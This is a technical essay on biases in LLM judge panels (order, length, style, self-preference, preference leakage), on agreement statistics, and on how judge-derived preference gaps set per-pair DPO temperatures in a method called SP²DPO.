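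Averaging a judge's probabilities over both presentation orders shrinks the gap when position bias is strong. If the correct log-odds for A are 1 (73%) and position shifts them by 3, the judge gives A 98% in one order and 12% in the other. The average is 55%, or log-odds of only 0.2. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover the correct value if the shift is equally large in both orders. If the judge gives only a winner, and its choice reverses when the order is swapped, the pair becomes a tie. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, point out that this also discards any real preference the judge had. In their panel of four open-weight judges, it happened on 55.4% of pairs.

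*DIAL* (2026) draws on an alternative that adds display order to the Bradley–Terry model as a separate term. In its simplest form, the probability that A is better is $\sigma(r_A - r_B + \delta_j)$ when judge $j$ sees A first and $\sigma(r_A - r_B - \delta_j)$ when it sees B first. A developer could estimate $\delta_j$ from a sample of pairs shown in both orders, then show each remaining pair once and subtract the estimated order effect. The sample would have to use the same template as the remaining pairs, because changing the layout can reverse the sign of $\delta_j$.

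### Length

A judge has a length bias if it gives longer responses more credit than their content deserves. Before Zarei and colleagues equalized the lengths of the summaries, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average. Small length differences remained after equalization, and the longer summary still won 57%.

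*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much judges' scores rise with answer length. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 clinical questions from physicians. Each model then scored all eight answers to each question from 0 to 5 on five criteria. When the same judge scored answers to the same question, a doubling of length went with an increase of 0.59 points, or 12% of the scale, after adjusting for which model wrote the answer and the answer's position. A shift of 12% on SP²DPO's scale would add about 0.03 to β, as much as the lowest β that any pair receives. Some of the increase may be deserved, since completeness was one of the criteria and longer answers can cover more.

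A developer can correct for length by regression. The idea resembles the length-controlled win rate, but it applies to each pair:

$$g_i = a + b \log_2\frac{\ell_{w,i}}{\ell_{l,i}} + e_i$$

Here $\ell_{w,i}$ and $\ell_{l,i}$ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses in pair $i$, $a$ is a constant, $b$ is the amount that each doubling of the length ratio adds to the gap, and $e_i$ is the remainder. After the fit, the developer subtracts the length term. If $b = 0.12$ and the preferred response is twice as long, a gap of 0.40 becomes 0.28. But if half of $b$ comes from longer responses being more complete, the right value is 0.34, and the correction has removed part of a real difference in quality. Estimating $b$ from deliberately padded responses would avoid this, because padding adds length without adding content.

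SP²DPO relies instead on its instruction not to reward length. He and colleagues compare the three templates, but this can't isolate the instruction's effect because every template includes some version of it.

Instructing a judge to ignore length may not remove its length bias, since a similar approach failed against a different bias. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a prompt meant to stop GPT-4 from favoring models trained on its outputs. On pairs with human labels, GPT-4 wrongly favored such a model more often than it wrongly rejected it, by 17.8 percentage points without the prompt and 18.3 with it. An instruction about length may work better because length is easier to see, but it could also make the judge penalize useful detail. Scoring a few hundred padded responses with and without the instruction would show whether it works for a given judge.

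### Style

A judge can also give tone and presentation more weight than accuracy. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered one model's answers and measured how much its benchmark score fell. Changing an important fact in every answer lowered the score by 13%, compressing the answers lowered it by 63%, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. They also asked four judges to rate five criteria and then give an overall verdict. Style ratings predicted the verdict almost perfectly, while ratings for conciseness, another of the criteria, had a correlation with it of only 0.11.

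If gap scores follow the same pattern, a rude response will produce a larger gap than a false one, and training will put the most weight on tone. SP²DPO's category order doesn't prevent this, because a judge can classify a difference as factual and still give it a low magnitude.

Li and colleagues provide newer evidence that surface features affect verdicts. They had a model rewrite responses to remove their characteristic style while keeping the content. For models trained on GPT and Gemini outputs, the judges' bias towards the related model fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the style, to 9.8% without the formatting, and to 11.2% with only the wording changed.

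### A judge's own outputs

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own text. A simple win rate can't measure it because the judge's answers may be better. Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the ranks the other seven judges gave that answer. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places out of eight on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompts did not say which model wrote each answer, and adding the names reduced the average by only 0.09 places.

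A judge that favors its own answers may score them higher or lower than other judges do. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave its own answers 0.67 points more than the other judges gave them. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did, yet ranked them 2.2 places higher. Terra probably scores all answers strictly, which lowers the scores it gives itself without lowering its rank. Comparing ranks removes the effect of strictness, but it also discards the size of the preference in points, which a developer needs to correct a gap.

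Researchers disagree about how much of judges' apparent self-preference is bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports strong self-preference in GPT models and Claude Sonnet 3.5 relative to human scores, and adjusting for length barely changed the result. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality and excluding two judges that barely separated good answers from bad ones. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a judge may choose its own wrong answer simply because the question is hard. It proposes checking how often the judge chooses an equally weak answer from another model of similar ability.

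Ansari and colleagues keep the answer fixed across judges, but a judge may still rate its own answer highly because it relies on the same facts, whether or not they are correct. Their physician review was still incomplete. There is therefore strong evidence that judges rate their own answers higher than other judges do, but weaker evidence that these ratings are higher than the answers deserve.

### Related models and preference leakage

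Judges can also favor other models from their own family. Awuni and colleagues tested this with Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models on 194 prompts, and no judge scored its own outputs. Support was 55.1% for answers from the judge's own family and averaged 48.3% for answers from other families. In Bradley–Terry terms, this adds about 0.27 to the difference in reward. Judges also found text from their own family easier to predict. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%, which suggests that familiarity explains part of it.

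Estimates of a judge's bias toward its own model family depend on which scores are compared. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen look heavily biased, at 16 percentage points, and Yi unbiased. But this comparison mixes bias with answer quality, and Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' support for the same family, Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 points.

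Preference leakage is a less direct version of the same problem, in which a judge favors a model because it was trained on data from the judge or a related model. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, trained small models to imitate the answers, and had all three models judge the results. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a trained model's win rate with the related judge exceeds its average win rate across that judge and one unrelated judge. For Mistral-7B models trained on GPT-4o and Gemini answers, the score was 23.6%. At that score, a model with an average win rate of 50% would win about 62% of the time with the related judge and 38% with the other. The effect was close to zero for the GPT-4o and Llama pair.

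Leakage was weaker between less closely related models. It was 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the same series and 2.8% when it came from an older series of the same family. It also depended on the training method, falling to 5.2% when GPT-4o and Gemini supplied only preference labels for DPO. This setup is the closest to SP²DPO, whose judges also supply scores rather than text, but Li and colleagues tested it with only one pair of judges.

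Dropping judges related to the models that wrote the responses is the obvious correction, but those judges can be hard to identify. In SP²DPO, this would exclude GPT-5-mini for any response by GPT-4, and arguably for responses by models trained on GPT outputs. But developers often don't disclose their training data, and the judges in Li and colleagues' tests could not recognize the outputs of models trained on their own answers. Dropping a judge also changes the rest of the score. Awuni and colleagues found that panel composition changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced across model families.

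A developer who knows which model wrote each response could drop a judge only from pairs that include a response by a related model. The panel would then vary between pairs, so the developer would need additive offsets to correct for generous judges. Another option is to calibrate the judge. Li and colleagues adjusted a judge's outputs using a held-out set, which reduced the excess of wrong verdicts in favor of related models from 17.8 to 7.3 percentage points.

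### Template wording and scoring habits

A template can bias scores through details unrelated to either response. Researchers test for this by changing the template and keeping the pair fixed. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), the order in which a prompt lists its score options or criteria affects the scores, and averaging over different orders reduces the effect. Adding an option can also affect order disagreement, even if the judge rarely chooses it. When Zarei and colleagues let DeepSeek-V3.1 answer "Equal" with the article first, it did so on one of 1,200 pairs, but its rate of order disagreement rose from 53% to 70%.

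Wording seems to matter most for small gaps. When Ansari and colleagues removed the scoring criteria from their prompt, judges kept the same order for two answers 91.5% of the time, but kept the full ranking of eight answers only 16.1% of the time. Using several templates can average out such effects only if the templates differ in the relevant detail. All three SP²DPO templates list the categories from safety to style and show the preferred response first, so the median over them can't remove any bias these choices cause.

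Some judges also score strictly or use only a narrow part of the scale. In the medical study, the weakest model ranked near the bottom but still received 66% of the available points. When a judge scores two responses separately, subtracting one score from the other cancels any constant strictness. But when it scores the gap directly, as in SP²DPO, there is no second score to subtract, so a judge that tends to score high reports larger gaps on every pair.

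Because all SP²DPO judges score the same pairs, a developer could standardize each judge's gaps by subtracting that judge's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes differences between judges in the average and spread of their gaps. But a judge's gaps may have a narrow spread because its scores don't separate good responses from bad ones, and standardizing them would then amplify noise.

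### What averaging can remove

Suppose that judge $j$ reports the gap

$$g_{ij} = g_i + (b + c_j)\,x_i$$

where $g_i$ is the correct gap, $x_i$ is a distracting feature such as the difference in length, $b$ is the average effect of that feature on judges in general, and $c_j$ is how far judge $j$ departs from the average. In a large and varied panel, the $c_j$ terms cancel and $b$ remains.

| Source of bias | Pattern across judges | Effect of averaging |
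|---|---|---|
| Order | Often the same direction under one layout | Scoring both orders helps more than adding judges |
| Length and style | Mostly the same direction | Most of the bias remains |
| Own or related outputs | Different judges favor different models | Shrinks if the judges come from different families |
| Template wording | Depends on the template | Shrinks if the templates differ in the relevant detail |
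| Strictness | Some judges score higher, others lower | Partly cancels, and the rest shifts all pairs equally |

Averaging judges' scores does not cancel their order biases when all the judges favour the same position, even if the biases differ in size. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated the order effects of three judges at −0.11, −0.57 and −2.35, where a negative number means a lean towards the second response. Their mean is −1.01, a larger bias than two of the three judges have alone.

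Length can mislead a whole panel in the same way. Suppose that two responses are equally good, but the preferred one is four times as long. Each doubling of length adds 0.10, 0.12 or 0.14 to the magnitude, depending on the judge:

| Judge | Magnitude | Confidence | Effective gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.170 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.216 |
| C | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.252 |

The correct gap is 0, but the judges' mean is 0.213, so β is 0.087 instead of 0.030. The judges score the longer response higher with confidence because it visibly contains more detail, and their agreement makes the result look reliable. Damping by disagreement would not correct this error, nor would adding judges with the same preference for longer responses. CARE might correct it if it separated length from quality.

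### Training a less biased judge

If judges share a bias, one option is to change the judges. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained judge models of 2 to 8 billion parameters in three stages. The first taught the judge to apply written scoring criteria. The second used DPO on pairs of judgments, where the preferred judgment was meant to stay the same when answer order, length or formatting changed, and the rejected one showed a bias. The third rewarded the judge when the scores it gave answers separately agreed with its direct comparisons.

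Training raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement with human labels from 69.6% to 76.8% on a test set. Without the debiasing stage, agreement was 75.7%, so that stage added only about one point. Agreement between separate scores and direct comparisons rose from 60.6% to 65.5% on Yang and colleagues' own benchmark. They do not report how often the trained judge changes its verdict with order or length, so it is unclear how much the bias fell. The preferred judgments also came from a stronger judge, whose biases could carry over. Even if a judge's verdicts were perfectly stable, the accuracy of its gap sizes would have to be tested separately.

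### From the gap to the trained model

A length bias in the measured gap changes which pairs influence training most. For example, two pairs might each have a true gap of 0.24 and a judge confidence of 0.9, but the preferred response is four times as long as the rejected one in the first pair and a quarter as long in the second. If length adds 0.12 per doubling, the measured gaps are 0.48 and 0, which give β values of 0.147 and 0.030 instead of 0.088 for both. A pair's influence at the start of training is proportional to its β, so the first pair has almost five times the influence of the second. Across many such pairs, the model learns to write longer answers even if the labels favor length no more than they should.

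An evaluator with the same bias will count the longer answers as an improvement. This can happen with the raw AlpacaEval win rate, and the length-controlled version can still reward style preferences that the judge shares with the models that scored the training data. He and colleagues advise developers to keep those models separate from the benchmark's judge. They only partly do this themselves, because their panel includes GPT-5-mini, which comes from the same developer as AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4 Turbo. Li and colleagues' DPO result suggests that any resulting leakage is small.

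A judge from an unrelated family would reduce this risk further, but it could still share the panel's preference for length or polish. Human ratings and tasks with checkable answers are a more independent test. Developers can also easily compare average answer length before and after training to see whether a higher win rate came with longer answers.

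## Agreement between judges and how much a panel adds

A developer with several judges' scores for every pair can measure how well the judges agree without collecting human labels. But high agreement is reassuring only if the judges could easily have disagreed, and if they agree because of the responses' quality rather than a shared bias.

### Agreement on a winner

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

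$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is how often the judges would agree if each gave its answers at random but at its usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Percent agreement and kappa can rank the same results in opposite orders. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B to compare answers from six versions of a small model with reference answers. The judges agreed on 90.0% of 1,180 comparisons, but kappa was 0.347. On questions from another benchmark, MT-Bench, Llama 3 70B and a Mistral model agreed on 70.6% of 480 comparisons, but kappa was higher, at 0.491.

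Kappa was low for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B because both nearly always gave the same answer. On average, DeepSeek-V3 preferred the small model's response 90.7% of the time and Llama 3 70B did so 92.3% of the time. By chance alone, they would agree on this share of comparisons:

$$0.907 \times 0.923 + 0.093 \times 0.077 \approx 0.844$$

Agreement could therefore exceed chance by at most 15.6 points. The judges exceeded it by 5.6, which gives a kappa of about 0.36, close to the reported value. Chance agreement was only about 42% on MT-Bench, where the judges could also declare a tie and no answer was as dominant.

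Despite the 90% figure, the judges rarely agreed on the exceptions, where the reference answer was preferred. The win rates imply that both judges preferred it in only about 40 of the roughly 160 comparisons in which at least one did.

Nguyen and colleagues also report a version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at 50%, which gives 0.80 for the first pair of judges and 0.41 for the MT-Bench pair. This version is reasonable for checking that both judges favor the same training method overall. But a developer measuring preference gaps needs the judges to find the same exceptions, such as pairs with a trivial gap or a wrong label, and ordinary kappa tests that better.

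### Agreement on the size of a gap

Kappa in this form compares categories, so it treats scores of 0.80 and 0.81 as a plain disagreement. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is better suited to numerical gaps. It is the share of all variation in the scores that comes from real or perceived differences between pairs:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{pair}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{pair}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

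The term $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$ is the variation from some judges scoring higher than others on every pair, and $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ is everything else. A developer who doesn't mind constant differences in strictness can leave out $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$. Krippendorff's alpha is a close alternative that also works when some scores are missing. It is one minus the ratio of the average squared difference between scores for the same pair to the average squared difference between scores drawn from the whole dataset.

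Both measures depend on how varied the pairs are. The ICC of the SP²DPO judges' median gaps is 0.95 across five of the published examples: the turkey vulture, Erin's solution, palak paneer (with its median corrected), the award winner and the dog. If we keep only the vulture, Erin and palak paneer, which all have large gaps, the ICC falls to 0.59, even though the average difference between two judges' scores also falls, from 0.09 to 0.06. The ICC is lower because the gaps for these three pairs are so alike that small differences between judges matter more.

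Results from five hand-picked pairs can't be generalized to the other 59,955, but they show why a single ICC for a whole preference dataset can mislead. A high value may mean only that the judges can tell Erin's pair from the dog pair, which is easy. Separate ICCs for pairs with small, medium and large gaps, reported alongside the average difference between judges, are more informative.

### Agreement with people

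Judges can agree with one another much more than they agree with people. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where a chatbot should place an advertisement in its answer. They took 258 conversations, inserted the same advertisement in four positions, and had people compare the versions in pairs. People answered six questions, including which version they preferred overall and in which one the advertisement was easier to notice, and could answer "tie". The advertisement was marked as sponsored in half of the comparisons. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3, then answered the same questions.

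When the advertisement was marked, two judges agreed on overall preference 73% of the time on average, but a judge agreed with the human answer only 52% of the time. A shared preference among the judges partly explains this. Seven of the eight most favored placing the advertisement at the end of the answer, whether or not it was marked. People favored the end only when the advertisement was marked, and otherwise preferred it late in the answer itself.

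Combining the judges didn't help:

| Judge | Match with people, marked | Match with people, unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Majority of eight judges | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after training on human answers | 50.5% | 55.8% |

Qwen3-8B is far smaller than most of the other judges, and before training it was the worst in both conditions. After Ai and colleagues trained it with DPO on human answers about other conversations, it beat every other judge and the majority vote. Because it was trained on this particular task, the result doesn't show that it is a better judge in general. The low percentages also overstate the judges' failings, because the dataset has only one human answer for each question, and another person might have answered differently. Still, the human answers clearly contained information that the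 eight larger models couldn't provide, even together.

### Nine judges and two effective votes

The case for panels of language models goes back to *Replacing Judges with Juries* by Verga and colleagues (2024). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that panels of smaller, varied models in that study did better than single large judges on six datasets. The reasoning dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters are each right more often than not, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

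Kohli points out that Verga and colleagues compared panels with the average judge, which a panel should beat easily. Kohli instead compared a panel with its best member. In the main task, as in the award-winner pair, judges read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and the most common label counted as the right answer. Kohli drew 1,000 items, split equally among those with low, medium and high human disagreement.

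The nine judges came from seven developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each was wrong on 28% to 36% of items. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some items being harder than others. The actual vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for Qwen3-32B alone.

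The judges tended to make errors on the same items, with an average correlation of 0.391 between two judges' errors. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, whereas fewer than one such shared failure would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of those 51 items, all nine gave the same wrong answer, so unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.98% expected under independence.

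Choosing judges from different developers barely reduced the correlation. It averaged about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different developers. More complex voting rules didn't improve the results much either. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items raised the panel's score by 0.2 points, and the Dawid–Skene method lowered it by 1.3.

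The panel also did worse than its best member on other tasks, by 6.5 points on a second set of sentence pairs and by 2.5 points on a test of choosing the likelier explanation. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, the task closest to preference data, the panel scored 92.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 95.5%. A panel still protects developers from picking a bad judge when they have no labels to identify the best one.

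### Deriving the effective number

The "two effective votes" come from a formula for the variance of an average. Suppose $n$ judges have errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their mean adds up $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{1}{n^2}\Big[n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2\Big] = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

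With independent errors, the mean of $n_{\text{eff}}$ judges would have variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For nine judges and $\rho = 0.391$, this is $9/4.128$, or 2.18. As $n$ grows, the result approaches $1/\rho$, so no number of judges with this correlation is worth more than 2.56 independent ones. Three judges are worth 1.68 and five are worth 1.95, so most of the benefit comes from the first few judges. At the average correlation of 0.78 that *JudgeMoE* found, three judges would be worth only 1.17.

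Some of the correlation may come from the way Kohli defines an error. If people split almost evenly over an item, a judge that sides with the slightly smaller group counts as wrong. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were among the third with the most human disagreement. But the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent judges on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench.

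The formula leaves out errors that are the same on every pair, such as all judges scoring 0.1 too high. It also describes averages, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. It suits SP²DPO, which averages its judges, though errors in gap scores could be more or less correlated than wrong answers about sentences.

### Dividing calls between judges and templates

With several templates, there is a choice between adding judges and asking the same judges again. Suppose the error in one score has three parts: one that every judge makes on that pair, one that a particular judge makes under every template, and one that is new with each call. Call their variances $S$, $A$ and $C$. The mean over $J$ judges and $K$ templates then has an error variance of

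$$S + \frac{A}{J} + \frac{C}{JK}$$

Adding judges reduces both $A$ and $C$, while adding templates reduces only $C$. Neither reduces $S$.

A template sometimes shifts every judge's scores in the same way. For example, the learning-signal template might lead every judge to give a low score to a pair whose rejected response needs only a small repair. This shared shift adds a term $T/K$, which adding more judges can't reduce.

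The table compares designs under two sets of illustrative values, each with a total variance of 1 for a single call. The first set has no shared template effect, with $S = 0.4$, $A = 0.3$ and $C = 0.3$, so two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.4, close to Kohli's figure. The second set adds a shared template effect by moving half of $C$ to $T$, so $C$ and $T$ are each 0.15.

| Judges × templates | Calls per pair | Variance, no shared template effect | Variance, shared template effect |
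|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 × 3 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 3 judges, each with a different template | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 × 3 | 9 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 9 × 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

With three calls, three judges are better than three templates under both sets of values. With nine calls, nine judges are best if templates have no shared effect, but SP²DPO's three-by-three design is slightly better if templates do have one. Giving each of three judges its own template works best with three calls, and it comes close to the full design with a third of the calls. The assignment should stay the same for every pair, so that a strict judge or template shifts all gaps equally.

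$A$ and $C$ could plausibly be equal for SP²DPO. In the five published pairs above, the variance between judges and the variance between one judge's templates are both about 0.005. This is weak evidence, because the award-winner pair accounts for more than half of each variance. In Kohli's experiments, rewording the question or reversing the order of the labels left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18, and asking for written reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Different judges therefore fail together under each prompt, but these results don't settle whether $A$ and $C$ are equal, because they don't measure how much one judge's errors change between prompts.

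The formula is for plain means, and a median over three templates would reduce $C$ somewhat less.

### What the calls cost

SP²DPO used about 540,000 calls, or about 549,000 plus retries if we include the pairs that He and colleagues later dropped. Their formula for the cost is the number of calls times the tokens each call reads and writes times the price of those tokens, but they don't give a total. They limited each answer to 64 tokens, so reading the prompt and the two responses probably accounts for most of the cost.

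Suppose each call uses 1,000 input tokens at \$1 per million and 64 output tokens at \$4 per million. Nine calls per pair would cost about \$690 in total, and three would cost about \$230. The developer pays this once and can reuse the scores for any number of training runs, so even the larger sum is small next to the cost of most research projects. Long responses or a more expensive judge could make it several times higher.

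Still, in the table, spending the extra \$460 to move from three judges with different templates to the full three-by-three design lowers the variance from 0.60 to 0.57 at best to 0.53. At a dollar each, the same money would buy 460 human ratings, which could reveal the size and direction of $S$.

### What disagreement means

Judges may give a pair different scores because one of them is wrong, because the template is vague, or because people would also disagree about the pair. The pattern of the nine scores gives some evidence of the cause. For the award winner, Gemini-2.0-Flash gave a lower gap than Qwen-Max under every template, so the difference comes from the judges rather than the wording. Gemini may still be right, because the label on this pair is debatable. GPT-5-mini's gap for the same pair fell by half under the learning-signal template, which suggests that the change came from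 the question the template asked. He and colleagues recommend recording disagreement between templates separately from disagreement between judges to distinguish these cases.

Judges disagree across the whole dataset when a question is vague or personal. In Ai and colleagues' study, the same eight judges read the same marked advertisements for every question. Their average kappa was 0.57 on which advertisement was easier to notice but only 0.14 on which one they would be more likely to click. When the two versions changed places, their answers were inconsistent 42% of the time for clicking and 22% for noticing. A much lower kappa on one question than on another suggests that the low-scoring question needs rewriting or has no single answer.

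Disagreement within a panel is only loosely related to disagreement among people. In Kohli's data, the rank correlation between the two was 0.30, and the panel's votes differed most from people's where people were most divided. The share of votes that would have to move to make the two distributions match averaged 19% on the items with the least human disagreement and 35% on those with the most. Judges with correlated errors tend to agree on one answer where people would give several, so people may still be divided when three judges agree on a large gap.

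The panel's majority was right on 90.9% of the items where the judges were unanimous, but on only 63.1% of those where any judge dissented. It makes sense to trust pairs with dissent less, but lowering their estimated preference gaps is not always the right response.

Random error in the scores is a reason to move a gap towards the average, not towards zero. Suppose that gaps across similar pairs have mean $m$ and variance $G$, and that the panel's mean score $\bar g$ has an error variance of $V$. The best linear estimate of the gap is

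$$\hat g = m + \frac{G}{G+V}\,(\bar g - m)$$

With $m = 0.6$, $G = 0.04$ and $V = 0.02$, a score of 0.2 becomes 0.33. The original score is probably too low, because most similar pairs have larger gaps. Damping by disagreement would wrongly push it below 0.2.

Doubt about which response is better, by contrast, does justify a smaller gap. The SP²DPO judges can express this doubt only through low confidence, so a developer who wants to act on it should look for disagreement in confidence as well as in the effective gap. Constant strictness requires no change.

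A developer building a single model for everyone should probably not train it to strongly prefer either response when users are evenly split between them, because any gain for one group is a loss for the other. For a tutor that adapts to each student, like the one Puech and colleagues had in mind, the developer should instead estimate a separate preference gap for each kind of student.

Shrinking the mean score is most dangerous when one judge detects something the others miss. If two judges classify a difference as style and score it 0.1, while the third classifies it as safety and scores it 0.9, the mean is 0.37, and shrinking would lower it further. The third judge may have flagged a harmless answer by mistake, or it may be the only one to detect a dangerous dose in a medical answer. A formula that uses only the three scores can't distinguish these cases, but the conflicting categories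 make such pairs easy to find, and a person can check them.

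## Using the gap to set how hard each pair pushes

Once a pair has a single combined gap, a developer needs a way to put that number into the training loss. Two methods change how strongly a pair affects the model without changing its label. A loss weight $w_i$ multiplies the pair's whole loss, while a per-pair temperature $\beta_i$ replaces the shared $\beta$ inside the loss:

$$L_i^{\text{weight}} = -w_i \log \sigma(\beta \Delta_i), \qquad L_i^{\text{temp}} = -\log \sigma(\beta_i \Delta_i)$$

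SP²DPO uses temperatures. To compare the two, we need their gradients, which determine how each training step changes the model. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla L_i^{\text{weight}} = -\,w_i\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta_i)\,\nabla\Delta_i, \qquad \nabla L_i^{\text{temp}} = -\,\beta_i\,\sigma(-\beta_i\Delta_i)\,\nabla\Delta_i$$

In both cases, $\nabla\Delta_i$ is the direction of parameter change that raises the pair's implicit margin fastest. The number multiplying it is the pair's push.

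At the start of training every margin is zero and $\sigma(0)$ is one half, so the push is $w_i\beta/2$ with a per-pair weight and $\beta_i/2$ with a per-pair temperature. These are equal if $w_i = \beta_i/\beta$. For example, on the first step a temperature of 0.3 has the same effect as a weight of 3 on a loss with $\beta = 0.1$. The pushes differ once the margins move away from zero.

### Why no fixed weight can replace a temperature

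For a weight to reproduce a changed temperature throughout training, the two pushes would have to match at every margin the pair reaches. Setting them equal and solving for the weight gives

$$w_i = \frac{\beta_i\,\sigma(-\beta_i\Delta_i)}{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta_i)} = \frac{\beta_i}{\beta}\cdot\frac{1+e^{\beta\Delta_i}}{1+e^{\beta_i\Delta_i}}$$

The right-hand side depends on the current margin unless $\beta_i = \beta$, so no fixed weight can equal it at every margin. For example, with $\beta_i = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the weight would have to be 3 at a margin of 0, about 0.53 at 10, and about 0.06 at 20.

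He et al. prove the result for three distinct, non-zero margins. They need three because the ratio changes direction once, at a negative margin, so it can take the same value at two margins but not at three. Two margins are enough if both are positive.

The condition in their proposition is slightly wrong, however. It requires three examples with different margins under the same model parameters, but each example has its own weight, so one could still choose three weights that match all three pushes at that moment. The proof needs the margin of a single pair to take three values as the model changes, which happens to practically every pair during training. The proof also compares the pushes pair by pair, which assumes that a mismatch on one pair can't cancel a mismatch on another. Neither problem affects the conclusion in practice, but the result rules out only fixed weights. A developer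 who recalculated the weight from the margin at every step could reproduce any temperature exactly.

### When a higher temperature pushes harder

He et al. give larger gaps higher temperatures because they expect a higher $\beta_i$ to enforce a preference more strongly. The table shows a test of this at the two ends of their range, 0.03 and 0.3, along with the weights that give the same pushes at the start of training with a shared $\beta$ of 0.1.

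| Margin Δ | Push, β = 0.3 | Push, β = 0.03 | Push, weight 3 | Push, weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.286 | 0.017 | 0.219 | 0.022 |
| 0 | 0.150 | 0.015 | 0.150 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.014 | 0.113 | 0.011 |
| 10.4 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.078 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.0007 | 0.011 | 0.036 | 0.004 |

At a margin of zero, the high-temperature pair pushes ten times as hard as the low-temperature one, as intended. If the model has moved the wrong way and the margin is −10, the ratio is nearly 17. But the high-temperature push also fades much faster as the margin grows, and the two pushes become equal when

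$$\frac{0.3}{1+e^{0.3\Delta}} = \frac{0.03}{1+e^{0.03\Delta}}$$

which happens at a margin of about 10.4. Beyond that point, the pair with the lower temperature pushes harder, and at a margin of 20 it pushes about 14 times as hard. With weights, the ratio stays at ten to one at every margin.

Two pairs reach equal pushes at a smaller margin when their temperatures are closer together. Erin's pair has a $\beta$ of 0.294 and the dog pair has a $\beta$ of 0.059, so Erin's pair pushes five times as hard at first. Their pushes become equal at a margin of about 8.5.

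These margins are not extreme. The log-probability of a response is a sum over all its tokens, so small changes per token add up. If both responses are 200 tokens long, raising the probability of every preferred token by 2.6% and lowering that of every rejected token by 2.6% produces a margin of about 10.4.

Differentiating the push with respect to $\beta$ gives a more general rule. A small increase in temperature strengthens the push when $\beta\Delta$ is below about 1.28, where the model's implied probability for the label is 78%, and weakens it above that point. The claim by He and colleagues therefore holds for pairs that the model has not yet clearly separated and reverses for the rest.

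They see this fading as an advantage because it concentrates training on pairs that still need work. That makes sense for Erin's pair, where the model can stop once it reliably gives the right answer. It makes less sense for pairs with doubtful labels. A low temperature is supposed to limit the damage from such a pair, but the push only falls from 0.015 at a margin of 0 to 0.011 at a margin of 20. With a weight of 0.3, the push starts at the same level and falls to 0.004. For a long training run on noisy labels, a low weight is therefore safer than a low temperature.

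### β as the tie to the reference model

In DPO's derivation, however, $\beta$ multiplies the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a high $\beta$ should keep the trained model closer to where it started.

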